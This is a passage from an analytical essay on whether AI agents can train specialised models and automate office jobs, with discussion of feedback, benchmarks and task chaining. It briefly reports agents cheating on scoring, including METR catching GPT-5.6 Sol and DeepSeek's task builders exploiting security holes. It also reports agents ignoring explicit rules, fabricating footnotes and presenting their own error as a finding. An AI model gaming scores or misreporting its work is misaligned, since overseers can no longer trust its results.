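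A user with few examples can't provide reliable scores, so how well an agent does before it has any scores to learn from is more relevant to them. Chen and colleagues looked at each agent's first complete solution on MLE-bench Lite, a subset of 22 competitions. Their agent, Pro², studies the data and searches the literature before writing anything, and its first solution was good enough for a medal 57.6% of the time. A plain coding agent with the same language models managed 12.1%, and one that searched for methods without working out what the difficulties were managed 28.8%. Trial and error added much less, raising Pro²'s rate to 66.7% after five attempts. Knowing what usually works on a kind of problem is an inductive bias, and agents evidently get a lot of it from published work.

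Training can also put the skill into a much smaller model. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MLExpert*, started with a Qwen model of 35 billion weights that won medals in 37.9% of the Lite competitions. They first fine-tuned it on recordings of stronger models at work, and then used reinforcement learning on old Kaggle competitions, leaving out any that overlapped with the benchmark. Because a single run can last many hours, they didn't wait for the end to give the model its score. Every experiment within the run earned a reward of its own:

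- −1 if the model's code crashed, and −0.6 if it ran but produced nothing that the software could score;
- −0.4 for a valid entry below the medal threshold;
- 1 for bronze or silver, and 2 for gold;
- up to 0.2 more or less for a valid entry, depending on whether it was better or worse than the one before.

The trained model won medals in 72.7% of the Lite competitions. GPT-5.6 Sol won medals in 77.3% with the same software, a difference of about one competition in 22. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), from Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, reports a similar result on much less powerful hardware, a gaming graphics card limited to 12 gigabytes of memory. Software turned public datasets and old competitions into 5,758 practice tasks, and training on them raised a 35-billion-weight model's medal rate from 39.4% to 60.6%. A better search procedure raised it to 71.2%.

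This is the pipeline argument applied to the skill of training models, and it works. The practice tasks take little work to create because people had already collected and labelled the data for Kaggle, agreed on a measure of success, and left a leaderboard that Du and colleagues could use to define a good score. Frontis.AI's model also improved outside Kaggle, matching the best published result on seven of ten scientific tasks instead of five, though ten tasks are too few to conclude much.

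Medals are an imperfect measure because a medal line turns a small difference in score into success or failure, and an agent gets no credit for doing better in a competition where it still misses bronze. In *MLE-World*, gold medals and average placement rank two systems in opposite orders. An agent called AIDE won gold in 11.8% of its entries and a method called Fusion in only 5.9%, but Fusion submitted valid entries much more often (96.1% against 78.4%) and placed about ten percentile points higher on average. Fusion would be the better choice for an office, because a tool that fails outright a fifth of the time is a nuisance even if its best results are excellent. The competitions are also old, so many entrants worked without the pretrained models that an agent can now download, and the winning solutions are widely discussed online.

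### Work that no program can score

To train a model for an unfamiliar task, an agent has to decide what counts as success and notice when an approach is hopeless. Automatically scored tests are weak evidence of either ability. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined these abilities in a related kind of work, AI research. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet made public, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own model use, a separate budget for experiments, and access to the open web. An author of each original paper graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

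The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and put together complete manuscripts. Most of the group's collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

One of the questions was how to detect when a pretrained table model like TabPFN is receiving data unlike the data it learned from. The biologist will have a similar problem when a hospital sends slides with a different stain. The agent tried six statistics from inside the model, found that none worked well enough, and concluded that the model's internals offered no advantage for detecting such data. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the same question for months, called this "a huge leap".

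The other agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Software reviewers repeatedly rated both agents' papers as not good enough, and both agents responded by adding caveats to their conclusions instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw almost all of the same failures.

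Two papers are a small sample, and stronger models have appeared since. The reviewers also knew they were reading an AI's work and had their own preferred answers. The bigger limitation for this question is that training a macrophage detector is mostly engineering, which the agents did well. Routine tasks don't require original research, but a user with an unusual task may well need an agent that can tell whether an idea is bad or was just tested badly, and the agents were weak at this.

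The agents also had trouble with plain instructions. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, and the agents ignored rules about how long to explore and how often to ask for reviews. A person who handed over a task and found these lapses six days later would check the next piece of work more closely, which raises $c$, the cost of checking, in the arithmetic of delegation.

### Companies that already use agents to train models

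AI companies were among the first to give this work to agents. Kirgis and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model and had saved the company's researchers several weeks. That job had commercial consequences and was on a far larger scale than the ten-hour runs of PostTrainBench.

AI companies are unusually well placed to use an agent that trains models, because they know what they want the model to do, have tests for it, own enormous amounts of data, and employ people who can spot a poor result. Most offices have none of these advantages. Products sold to other firms, such as Trajectory's platform and Pioneer Agent, therefore still leave the customer to specify the task or what counts as doing it well, which is the part agents do worst.

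## Whether the feedback needed for training exists

PostTrainBench gave every agent a program that could score its models any number of times. An office that wants a model to deal with late suppliers has no such program, and nobody knows how to write one. Even an agent that is very good at training models can't improve one without a way to tell which attempts were better.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026), a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, argues that most work does not produce the feedback needed for training in a form AI companies can use. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed disputes the idea that AI systems able to automate AI research would soon surpass people at everything without leaving the data centre. That claim is broader than the one considered here, but most of his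 argument applies to any system that trains models.

### No practice, no skill

The argument has five steps:

1. Nobody gets good at most things without practice, and the same is true of AI. Models have outscored law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to practising law.
2. AI companies lack the data for practising most tasks. The internet is full of descriptions and advice, but it holds few records of people actually doing the work.
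3. Learning more from each example doesn't help, because for most tasks there are no examples in usable form.
4. Simulated practice doesn't help either. A system can't tell whether it is improving at a task it doesn't understand. In a market, moreover, the right answer depends on what other people want, and nobody knows that until they act.
5. The data will therefore appear only as people use AI throughout the economy, or as AI companies rebuild parts of the economy themselves. Both are slow.

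Coding is the exception because a code repository contains the work itself, whereas a book about a president only describes politics. Reed says there is "no Github for closing a Series B", meaning no public archive records, step by step, how start-ups raised their money.

Reed illustrates the second step with Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online. He says Claude writes persuasively about Dominion but plays it badly because its training rewarded advice that looks good rather than strategies that win. He illustrates the fourth step with Twilight Imperium, a game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning each round, but the plan is useless within minutes because his opponents don't behave as he imagined.

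The Dominion example is dated. Epoch AI's tests showed that by the autumn, models were getting better at an obscure board game with practice. This fits the claim that skill needs practice, but it also shows that a lack of data can end quickly once somebody supplies a copy of the game. Twilight Imperium is a harder case because a useful copy would have to include the opponents.

Two of the steps are weaker objections to the model-training system than to a sealed data centre. The user supplies examples, so the system doesn't start from nothing, although twenty good supplier reports don't record the phone calls behind them or the theories their author dropped. And a system that trains models for offices already operates in the economy, where Reed says the data will come from. The important questions for this system are how soon results come back, what they cost, and whether anyone can interpret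 them.

### Why computer use lagged behind coding

In a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asks why models had improved much more slowly at using computers than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item from a shop or submitted a tax return. He attributes this partly to a shortage of good image data and to the size of video, which takes up about a million tokens per hour. But he thinks people underrate another reason, which is that a task has to be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that many copies of a model must be able to attempt it from the same starting point.

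For a coding task, engineers copy a repository with a missing feature a thousand times and set an agent to work on each copy. But they can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in November 2025 that a practice environment has to be resettable, efficient and rewardable (quoted in Willison, 2025).

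The obvious remedy is to build copies of the websites. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and start-ups that build training environments in early 2026, report that a website replica costs around $20,000 and a good copy of a product like Slack about $300,000. Patel expected AI to get much better at using computers once it could write faithful copies itself.

A test of this had come out the month before. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Gym*, had coding agents build 94 mock web applications and then generate tasks for them and for 16 desktop programs:

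1. One agent sets up the starting state of a task on one virtual machine and the finished state on another.
2. A separate agent, which can't see the first one's scripts, writes a program to score attempts. If one agent did both jobs, the program would tend to check the steps the agent had taken instead of the result.
3. A coordinating agent sends them back to work until the scoring program can tell the two states apart.
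4. Language models vote on the quality of the task, and a strong model attempts it to show that it is solvable.

The group produced 32,112 tasks this way and used about a third of them for training. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of ordinary desktop tasks, training raised a smaller model's score from 54.5% to 62.1% and a larger one's from 62.2% to 72.6%. On WebArena, a browser test which they kept out of training, the gains were only 3.7 and 2.0 points. Going from 10 environments to 80 brought improvements that more practice in the same few did not. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) also found that agents trained on cloned sites did better on unfamiliar ones (*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*). Patel's prediction looks broadly right, though transfer to unfamiliar software is still modest.

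Commercial models have gone further. Digitalic's *GPT-5.4 supera l’uomo nei task desktop*, an Italian news report, says that GPT-5.2 scored 47.3% on OSWorld-Verified and that GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% in March 2026, compared with 72.4% for people. By August, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). The companies don't say how much of this improvement came from copied websites.

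Many of those tasks take a person only a few minutes. OSWorld 2.0 uses much longer tasks, on which Claude Opus 5 scores 68.3% with partial credit but 31.4% when only finished tasks count, according to the benchmark tracker Steel.dev. *OSWorld2.0*, the paper that introduced the test, reports that agents now fail mainly because they lose track of constraints, guess instead of asking, and skip checking their work, rather than because they struggle with clicking. A resettable copy of a website is good for practicing clicking, but agents will learn to ask questions there only if somebody builds tasks that reward asking.

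### One verdict after two years

Patel's harder cases are winning a lawsuit, building a business, trading profitably and getting a candidate elected. Their results take months or years, and nobody can go back and change one decision to find out whether it mattered.

A little statistics shows how bad this is. Suppose a law firm wins 50% of a certain type of case, and a new approach would win 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the firm needs about

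$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.5\times0.5+0.6\times0.4\,]}{(0.6-0.5)^2}\approx 384$$

cases for each approach, or nearly 770 in all. At twenty comparable cases a year, that takes 38 years. A coding agent can get through 770 attempts in an afternoon. The verdict is also a very thin signal, since a win or a loss carries at most one bit of information and the lawyers may have made several hundred decisions on the way to it.

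Better learning methods only partly solve this. Forethought proposes that AI systems could develop a learning method on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones, such as using accounting software or government computer systems, and repeat until it transfers. The resulting learner might need only a few verdicts, but the first would still take two years to arrive.

But no human litigator has learned from 770 verdicts under controlled conditions. Litigators must have learned most of what they know from other sources, such as a senior partner's comments on their drafts and the reasoning in old judgments. Reed treats the voter, the customer and the bottom line as the only tests that matter. They may well be the only final tests, but people evidently learn a lot from weaker signals.

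### Whether AI can set its own exercises

The pipeline argument depends on AI taking over the building of practice tasks. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) gave reasons to expect only gradual gains from this. Better environments had driven part of the progress of 2024 and 2025, so the existing trend already included their effect. AI would also help people build mediocre environments long before it could build good ones alone, so there was no reason to expect a sudden jump. The post's rough guess was that engineers need a few days to make a good new class of environment. On that guess, an AI would have to succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours, which seemed perhaps three years away.

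The part about thresholds has held up well. Building environments has become very cheap without any obvious leap in what models can do. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) generated 1,040 of them for $80 in model fees, about eight cents each, while the people Barber and Denain interviewed mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. But Barber and Denain also cite an estimate that a company spends about $2,400 on computing to train on each task, so training on a bad task wastes money even if the task was free to make.

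Bad tasks are also easy to make. *AutoGym* (2026) reports that tasks a model generates in one pass are often easy problems hidden behind convoluted wording. *LegoEnv* (2026) trained a model with 27 billion weights on 1,516 automatically assembled environments. The model's pass rate rose from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3%, which was not a statistically significant gain. Its score on the training environments kept climbing, a small-scale example of Goodhart's law. In a related experiment, weaker models that copied successful solutions became worse at recognising requests they should decline, because every practice task had asked for some action.

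Redwood Research may have been too cautious about timing, at least for software. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a September technical report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes an automated pipeline for producing coding tasks. One agent decides whether a software project can run and whether a program can check the work, then designs the task. Another agent builds it, several attempt it, one reviews the attempts and one fixes the faults. DeepSeek attributes essentially all the gains from post-training to the scale, variety and checkability of its data and environments. But it calls its model's ability to construct tasks "far from perfect", and its agents often tried to cheat, for instance by exploiting newly published security holes. The raw material also came from people, through public code and the working sessions of staff and partners.

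Outside software, creating feedback for training still takes more human work. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for several leading AI companies, says the main constraint is the shortage of human experts. He warns that anyone who tries to go too quickly will "just produce slop."

The hardest case is a domain that neither the AI nor its user knows well. A sceptic can argue that skill at building practice environments works only in domains the builder already understands, because otherwise the builder won't notice when a model has learned a quirk of the exercise that won't carry over to real work. The reply is that posing and checking a problem takes less expertise than solving it. A student reading a textbook notices things that don't make sense, turns them into questions, and after answering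 them is ready for harder questions. An AI could learn an unfamiliar domain the same way.

*ML-AutoResearch* (2026) describes software that generated and verified 555 machine-learning research tasks with no human input. GPT-5 improved on the starting solution at least some of the time in 65% of the tasks and never produced a valid solution in 13%. The automatic check confirmed that a task ran and gave a usable score, but not that it was worth learning. That check may be good enough in machine learning, because the model building the tasks has extensive knowledge of the field.

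The dispute matters less for the biologist, who can reject an unrealistic practice slide at a glance, than for an office manager who has never investigated a supplier and can't tell whether a practice investigation is realistic. The system would therefore be most dependable for people who could do the task themselves. It would save them time, but it would be less dependable for work that people delegate because a colleague knows more than they do.

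### Feedback other than results

When results are slow to arrive, a model can instead grade the work against a rubric, a list of things that good work should contain. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) split about 300 computer tasks into more than 2,800 intermediate goals and had language models judge whether agents reached them. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% by this method, compared with 83.4% when only the end result counted. A model in training can learn where it went wrong from scores for intermediate steps, but not from a single judgment of the end result. However, the benchmark relied on more than 67,000 human annotations, so the expertise still came from people.

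A judge that makes random mistakes is tolerable. Suppose it accepts a share $a$ of good work and a share $b$ of bad work. If one version of a model does good work with probability $p_1$ and another with probability $p_2$, the gap in their average scores is

$$(a-b)(p_1-p_2)$$

With $a=0.9$ and $b=0.3$, the gap shrinks to 60% of its true size, and detecting it takes roughly $1/0.6^2\approx2.8$ times as many attempts. The greater danger is that training finds the kinds of bad work the judge accepts, which raises $b$. Once $b$ equals $a$, no number of attempts is enough to detect the gap. Wang and colleagues chose scoring programs over model judges partly because noisy rewards make training unstable. Reed notes that even in coding, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test.

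AI may improve more slowly at work that needs a rubric, but the launch figures in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* give mixed evidence. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra rose from 22.4% to 64.6% on a set of scientific computing tasks, but only from 60.5% to 63.4% on a test of professional health questions graded by a model. It also gained little on DeepSWE, a coding test, rising from 72.7% to 74.1%. These three tests can't settle the question.

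Companies can also get feedback from how people use their products. Cursor, which makes a code editor, records which suggested edits programmers accept and uses this to keep retraining the model that suggests them. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay says this involves more than 400 million requests a day, all used to train the same skill. Patel knows of no released product that learns different things for different users, because one person's sessions provide too little data. DeepSeek partly solves this by rebuilding the software and circumstances of a session in which its model failed, so that the model can attempt the same job many times. This works when the model failed to fill in a form properly, but not when it failed because a supplier changed his mind.

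Forethought suggests recording the work instead. If 1,000 people in each job wore cameras and recorded their screens, four months would yield more than 300 years of experience per job. Most lawsuits last longer than four months, though, so the recordings would show a great deal of legal work but very few verdicts. McIntyre thinks such recordings are too unstructured for current methods. Firms may also refuse to hand over what makes them competitive. Forethought replies that a developer could train a model on one firm's data for that firm's exclusive use. The model-training system would do this, but it would not pool experience across firms.

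Written corrections carry much more information than a score. A partner who writes "you conceded the point about delivery dates too early" has identified the decision that mattered without waiting for a verdict. Self-distillation could then update the model's weights to reflect the correction. But a correction is only as good as its writer's judgment. The office manager can point out that a report is too long, but not that it gives the wrong cause.

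Finally, models might become good at uncheckable work by practising on checkable work. A comment on the AI newsletter Interconnects points out that many present abilities come from fairly distant generalisation. Some evidence supports this. Digitalic reports that GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals in 83% of comparisons on GDPval, which covers 44 occupations and includes much work that no program could score. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's own estimates for work inside the company between August and October 2026. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks building research infrastructure. If success depended only on how easily work can be checked, the order would probably be reversed. However, the standard for a good summary may be more lenient, and models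 have trained on far more emails than descriptions of OpenAI's servers. Forethought, which is optimistic overall, acknowledges that generalisation from reinforcement learning still seems fairly limited.

### Twelve tasks, sorted by feedback

The table below sorts twelve tasks by how soon, how cheaply and how clearly someone can tell good work from bad. The ratings are rough judgements and assume that the user gives a few examples and answers the system's questions.

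| Task | How soon | Cost of a check | How clear | Within the system's reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching bank payments to invoices | Seconds | Almost nothing | Very | Yes |
| Fixing a bug in tested software | Minutes | Almost nothing | Fairly; tests miss clumsy code | Yes |
| Entering orders in a sales system | Seconds | Low, given a copy of the system | Very | Yes |
| Assigning restaurant bills to accounts | Minutes | A bookkeeper's glance | Fairly | Yes |
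| Counting macrophages | Minutes | A biologist's time | Fairly; experts disagree | Yes, with enough checked slides |
| Cutting a podcast trailer | Minutes to days | The host's glance | A matter of taste | Probably, after many corrections |
| Preparing a small firm's tax return | Minutes for sums, years for disputed deductions | Low, then high | Mixed | Mostly |
| Reviewing a contract for risks | Hours | A lawyer's time | Omissions are hard to spot | In part |
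| Investigating a late supplier | Weeks | The manager's time | Poor; deliveries may improve anyway | A first draft |
| Choosing whom to hire | A year or more | A salary | Poor | Sorting applications at most |
| Conducting a lawsuit | Years | Very high | One verdict, many causes | Research and drafting |
| Deciding whether to open a branch | Years | The cost of the branch | Very poor | Supporting analysis only |

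Feedback on hiring is slow, and much of it never arrives, because a firm doesn't find out how the people it rejected would have done. A system trained on the firm's past choices would learn whom the firm likes to hire, which may differ from who does the job well.

Pooling experience could move some tasks up the table. A thousand law firms with twenty cases a year each would produce 770 verdicts in about two weeks, if the firms were willing to share their results and the cases were alike. Even a retailer that opens hundreds of branches learns mostly about the towns it chose, and the next town may have a competitor that none of the others had.

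## Whether a job is a set of trainable tasks

Suppose all twelve of those tasks were trainable, along with everything else that people do at a desk. The biologist would have one model that counts macrophages, another that runs the statistics and a third that drafts the paper. In the third week of an experiment, the counts from her untreated mice slowly rise. The counts are correct, and the statistics model correctly finds that the treated and untreated mice now differ less. Someone who had done both tasks herself would wonder whether the untreated mice had caught an infection, and would stop the experiment to find out.

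### What the pieces leave out

The software engineer Steve Newman made a general version of this point in *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an essay published in Second Thoughts just after GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Newman objects to the idea of teaching AI to handle long projects by training it separately on each piece, because a large project can't be divided so cleanly. When he finishes a piece of a big program, he has new code and also understands the problem a little better. He may have found a handy way to test that kind of code, or noticed something about the data. Twenty small insights like these can eventually make him rethink the whole approach. If a separate agent writes each piece and then loses its memory, no agent accumulates these insights.

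Even if a model were trained for every task, someone would still have to decide what to do next, keep track of what has happened, and notice when the plan is wrong. Newman thinks these skills matter more as projects get longer. Before a two-month project, he might spend two weeks building rough prototypes, which might make no sense if he had only one month. He suspects that people overlook these skills because nobody understands them well, and that this leads some people to expect AGI too soon.

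Someone also has to be responsible for the result, a requirement Newman doesn't discuss. A client whose tax return is wrong wants a person or firm that will correct it and pay the penalty. This depends more on contracts than on skill, and a firm could accept responsibility for fifty models much as it does for fifty employees. But whoever signs has to know the work well enough to take that risk, which brings back the problem of checking it.

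Newman's objection is strongest against agents that forget. A coordinating agent could keep notes from every model, but Patel's saxophone objection applies to these notes too, since people rarely write down that they understand a problem slightly better. A commenter on the essay thought agents were already forgetting less, but Newman suspected that some of this improvement was the kind that would never reach the goal.

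### Twenty steps in a row

Passing work from one model to the next also compounds their mistakes. If a project has $n$ steps, each comes out right with probability $p$, and any mistake spoils the result, then the project succeeds with probability

$$P=p^n$$

A 20-step project succeeds 36% of the time if each step succeeds 95% of the time, and 82% of the time if each step succeeds 99% of the time. The chance of success falls to about half after 14 steps at 95% and after 69 steps at 99%, so cutting the error rate to a fifth allows a project about five times as long with the same chance of success.

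This is too harsh where mistakes do little damage, and it assumes that nobody checks anything along the way. Suppose a checker catches a share $d$ of the faulty steps and never rejects a good one, and the model redoes whatever the checker rejects. A step that gets through is then right with probability

$$p'=\frac{p}{1-d(1-p)}$$

and the table gives the chance that all twenty steps are right.

| Each step right | No checking | Half of errors caught | Nine in ten caught |
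|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 59% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 98% |

A worker who makes five times as many mistakes does just as well if the checker catches nine in ten mistakes instead of half. With the better checker, the extra attempts in the 95% row add only about 5% more work, though checking may add much more.

AA-AnalystAgent, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, is a better measure of how reliable single steps are than an average score. It asks about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives OpenAI's result for GPT-6.2 Astra, which answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts. Its success rate on a single attempt must be between 62.5%, if it always fails the rest, and 91%, if it finds every question equally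 hard. Even at 91%, it would get twenty such questions in a row right only about 15% of the time.

### Single tasks

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on single pieces of professional work. Experts in 44 occupations wrote assignments based on their own jobs, and other experts compare a model's document, spreadsheet or slides with a professional's without knowing which is which. Making the test took hundreds of experts and probably millions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). When OpenAI published it in September 2025, the best model matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. Six months later, GPT-5.4 did so in 83% of them.

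Because scores on earlier tests are already close to the maximum, harder tests have followed. OpenAI's internal GDPval v2 uses longer assignments from consulting, finance and design, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. On Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test, any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure. This makes the test more like a chain of tasks in which one mistake ruins the final result. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2.

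In all these tests, someone has already decided what the assignment is and assembled the material for it. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, thinks that people do most of the problem-solving when they structure a problem, choose a model's design and prepare its data, leaving the model only simple computations. This description of training is out of date, since agents on PostTrainBench find their own data and choose their own methods. But people still define the assignment, even on PostTrainBench.

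### Whole freelance projects

A freelance commission contains many tasks that have to fit together. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, consists of 240 such commissions in 23 fields, including architecture, video, data analysis and game development. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, they represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each on average. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Human evaluators then compare it with a paid professional's work. The automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is judged at least as good.

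Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the scores Anthropic published on 9 November, which were 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The best score has doubled about every three months, but it can double only once more because the maximum is 100%. Hinchcliffe warns that 41.3% is not a share of jobs, since the test samples a restricted set of projects and leaves out most of what else a job involves.

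Checking has been part of this progress. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes a setup in which one agent does the work and another reviews it as a demanding client would, until the reviewer is satisfied or the money runs out. The Center found this useful because agents overrate their own output. One project called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a reviewer could discover only by opening the 3D file.

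The Center also built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators, and calibrated it on earlier models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%, so at most about a third of the projects it approved were good. Yet it may have caught as many as 88% of the bad projects, which would be excellent in the table above. A worker who is right 95% of the time makes few errors for the checker to miss, but GPT-5.5 failed on nearly every project. A checker that can make a good worker reliable may therefore still approve mostly bad work from a weak one.

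When the Center grouped the RLI projects by how long they took the professional, the agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Under the simple chain, agents should fail more often on longer projects. The results differ probably because human hours are a poor measure of how many steps an agent takes. Models finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they struggle to transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

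### Lengths of task

METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI capabilities and risks, does assume that longer tasks are harder. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and fits a curve to the results. In its usual form the curve is

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $k$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Most of the scoring is automatic.

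In METR's first paper on the subject, in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour. In Newman's essay that August, the newest model's horizon was around two hours. The horizon had by then doubled roughly every seven months for more than five years. If it continued at that pace, it would reach about ten hours by December 2026. If it doubled every four months, as some people saw in the later data, it would reach 32 hours. In February 2026, Epoch AI expected a horizon of about a day by the end of the year.

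Newman was puzzled that the trend was so steady, since a robot that can assemble ten bookshelves can presumably assemble twenty. He attributes the steadiness to large tasks containing smaller ones of every size, each requiring its own skills. A simpler explanation is that every step must succeed, so assembling twenty bookshelves offers twice as many chances to make a fatal mistake as assembling ten. If developers halve the error rate per step every seven months, the horizon will double just as often.

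METR's results are weak evidence about work outside software. Epoch AI reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking, though they are growing at about the same rate. A model with a five-hour horizon on software might manage only three minutes on these tasks. Agents can also make their horizons appear longer by finding a way around the scoring. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment.

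| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI gets | One assignment with its files | A client's brief and files | A defined task, mostly in software |
| Standard of success | Experts like the result at least as much as a professional's | Evaluators find it at least as good as a professional's | The task's scoring, mostly automatic |
| First result | Just under 50% (September 2025) | 2.5% (October 2025) | About an hour (March 2025) |
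| Later results | 83% (March 2026); 6.2-point gain on its successor (November 2026) | 41.3% (November 2026) | Two hours (August 2025); about a day forecast for the end of 2026 |

### Trying to automate an actual job

In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho says he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to when AI will be able to take over a job. Researchers need tests that they can run quickly and score automatically, so they choose well-defined tasks with a clear end. GDPval was one of the most realistic tests available, yet models caught up with the human experts on it within months while AI's effect on the economy stayed small. Ho proposes testing AI on tasks that people do at work and asking whether they would use its output.

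He tried this with three tasks from his own job, spending half an hour to an hour on each:

1. Claude Code rebuilt the web page for an economic model with over forty parameters. The page worked, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article from data that he supplied. After two rounds of comments, about forty in all, he would still rather have rewritten it from scratch.
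3. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser agent, copied a finished article into the newsletter's publishing software. It moved the main text but made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the result to more than ten thousand subscribers.

Ho gave AI an even chance of succeeding at these by late 2027, around the start of 2029 and mid-2028 respectively. He didn't expect to lose his job even then, because a different part of the work would become the bottleneck. For example, Epoch AI's staff prepare for podcasts by thinking up questions. If Claude became better at that, the hard part would be understanding the questions well enough to ask good follow-ups during the recording. Ho says people who decide that a job is "just doing Y" and then predict when AI will do Y will usually pick a date that is too early.

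One person's verdict on his own job is weak evidence, so Epoch AI repeated the exercise more carefully. It tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch AI would apply to an employee. Epoch AI counts that as failure because somebody would have to find and fix the other 35%. It had also dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and it has now partly automated that step.

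In one of the failures, an early mistake carried through a chain of steps. GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these missing answers as a key finding about the models. Nothing crashed, and each later step followed sensibly from the one before. A checker that only compared the analysis with the data would have passed it. Catching the mistake took the ability to recognize that so many missing answers were suspicious, the same ability the biologist needs with her untreated mice.

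The models were also weaker at picking up patterns from examples, which a system that works from a few examples would depend on, than at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. Given many samples of Epoch AI's graphic style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while the staff designer made a clean one. By November, newer models still did not meet the organisation's standard for employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that all six models it tested fell short, including Fable 5.2, which completes two-fifths of RLI projects. An RLI project is self-contained, whereas an employee has to gather much of the context for each task.

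Present failures are a weak basis for predicting later ones, though. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation works for tasks AI already does passably but badly underestimates progress on tasks it can't do at all. Andrew Ng's 2016 list of AI's important abilities left out programming, mathematics and answering questions. In March 2025, Erdil wrote that there was no good benchmark of remote work, and that current systems would do so poorly on one that a straight-line projection might put success decades or centuries away. The RLI came out seven months later, and the best score on it rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. Ho may be right that the bottleneck shifts, but it could move through a job much faster than he expects.

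### An agent that hands out the tasks

Someone who thinks a job is a set of trainable tasks can reasonably reply to Newman that splitting up the work, choosing which model to train for each part, joining the parts and watching for problems are also tasks. If a general agent can do them, the list of tasks covers the whole job.

Agents can already do a lot of this when they can test each part. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports an experiment in which an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. Starting from an empty folder, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days as they wrote, tested and reviewed code. The result boots on a laptop and has its own core, drivers, windows and installer. A project like that must have thousands of steps, and if each step had a 99% chance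 of success, even a thousand would all succeed less than once in 20,000 tries. The testing and reviewing must therefore have caught nearly every error that mattered. Code suits this approach because a program's failure to start is easy to detect, and operating systems are also among the best-documented products in computing.

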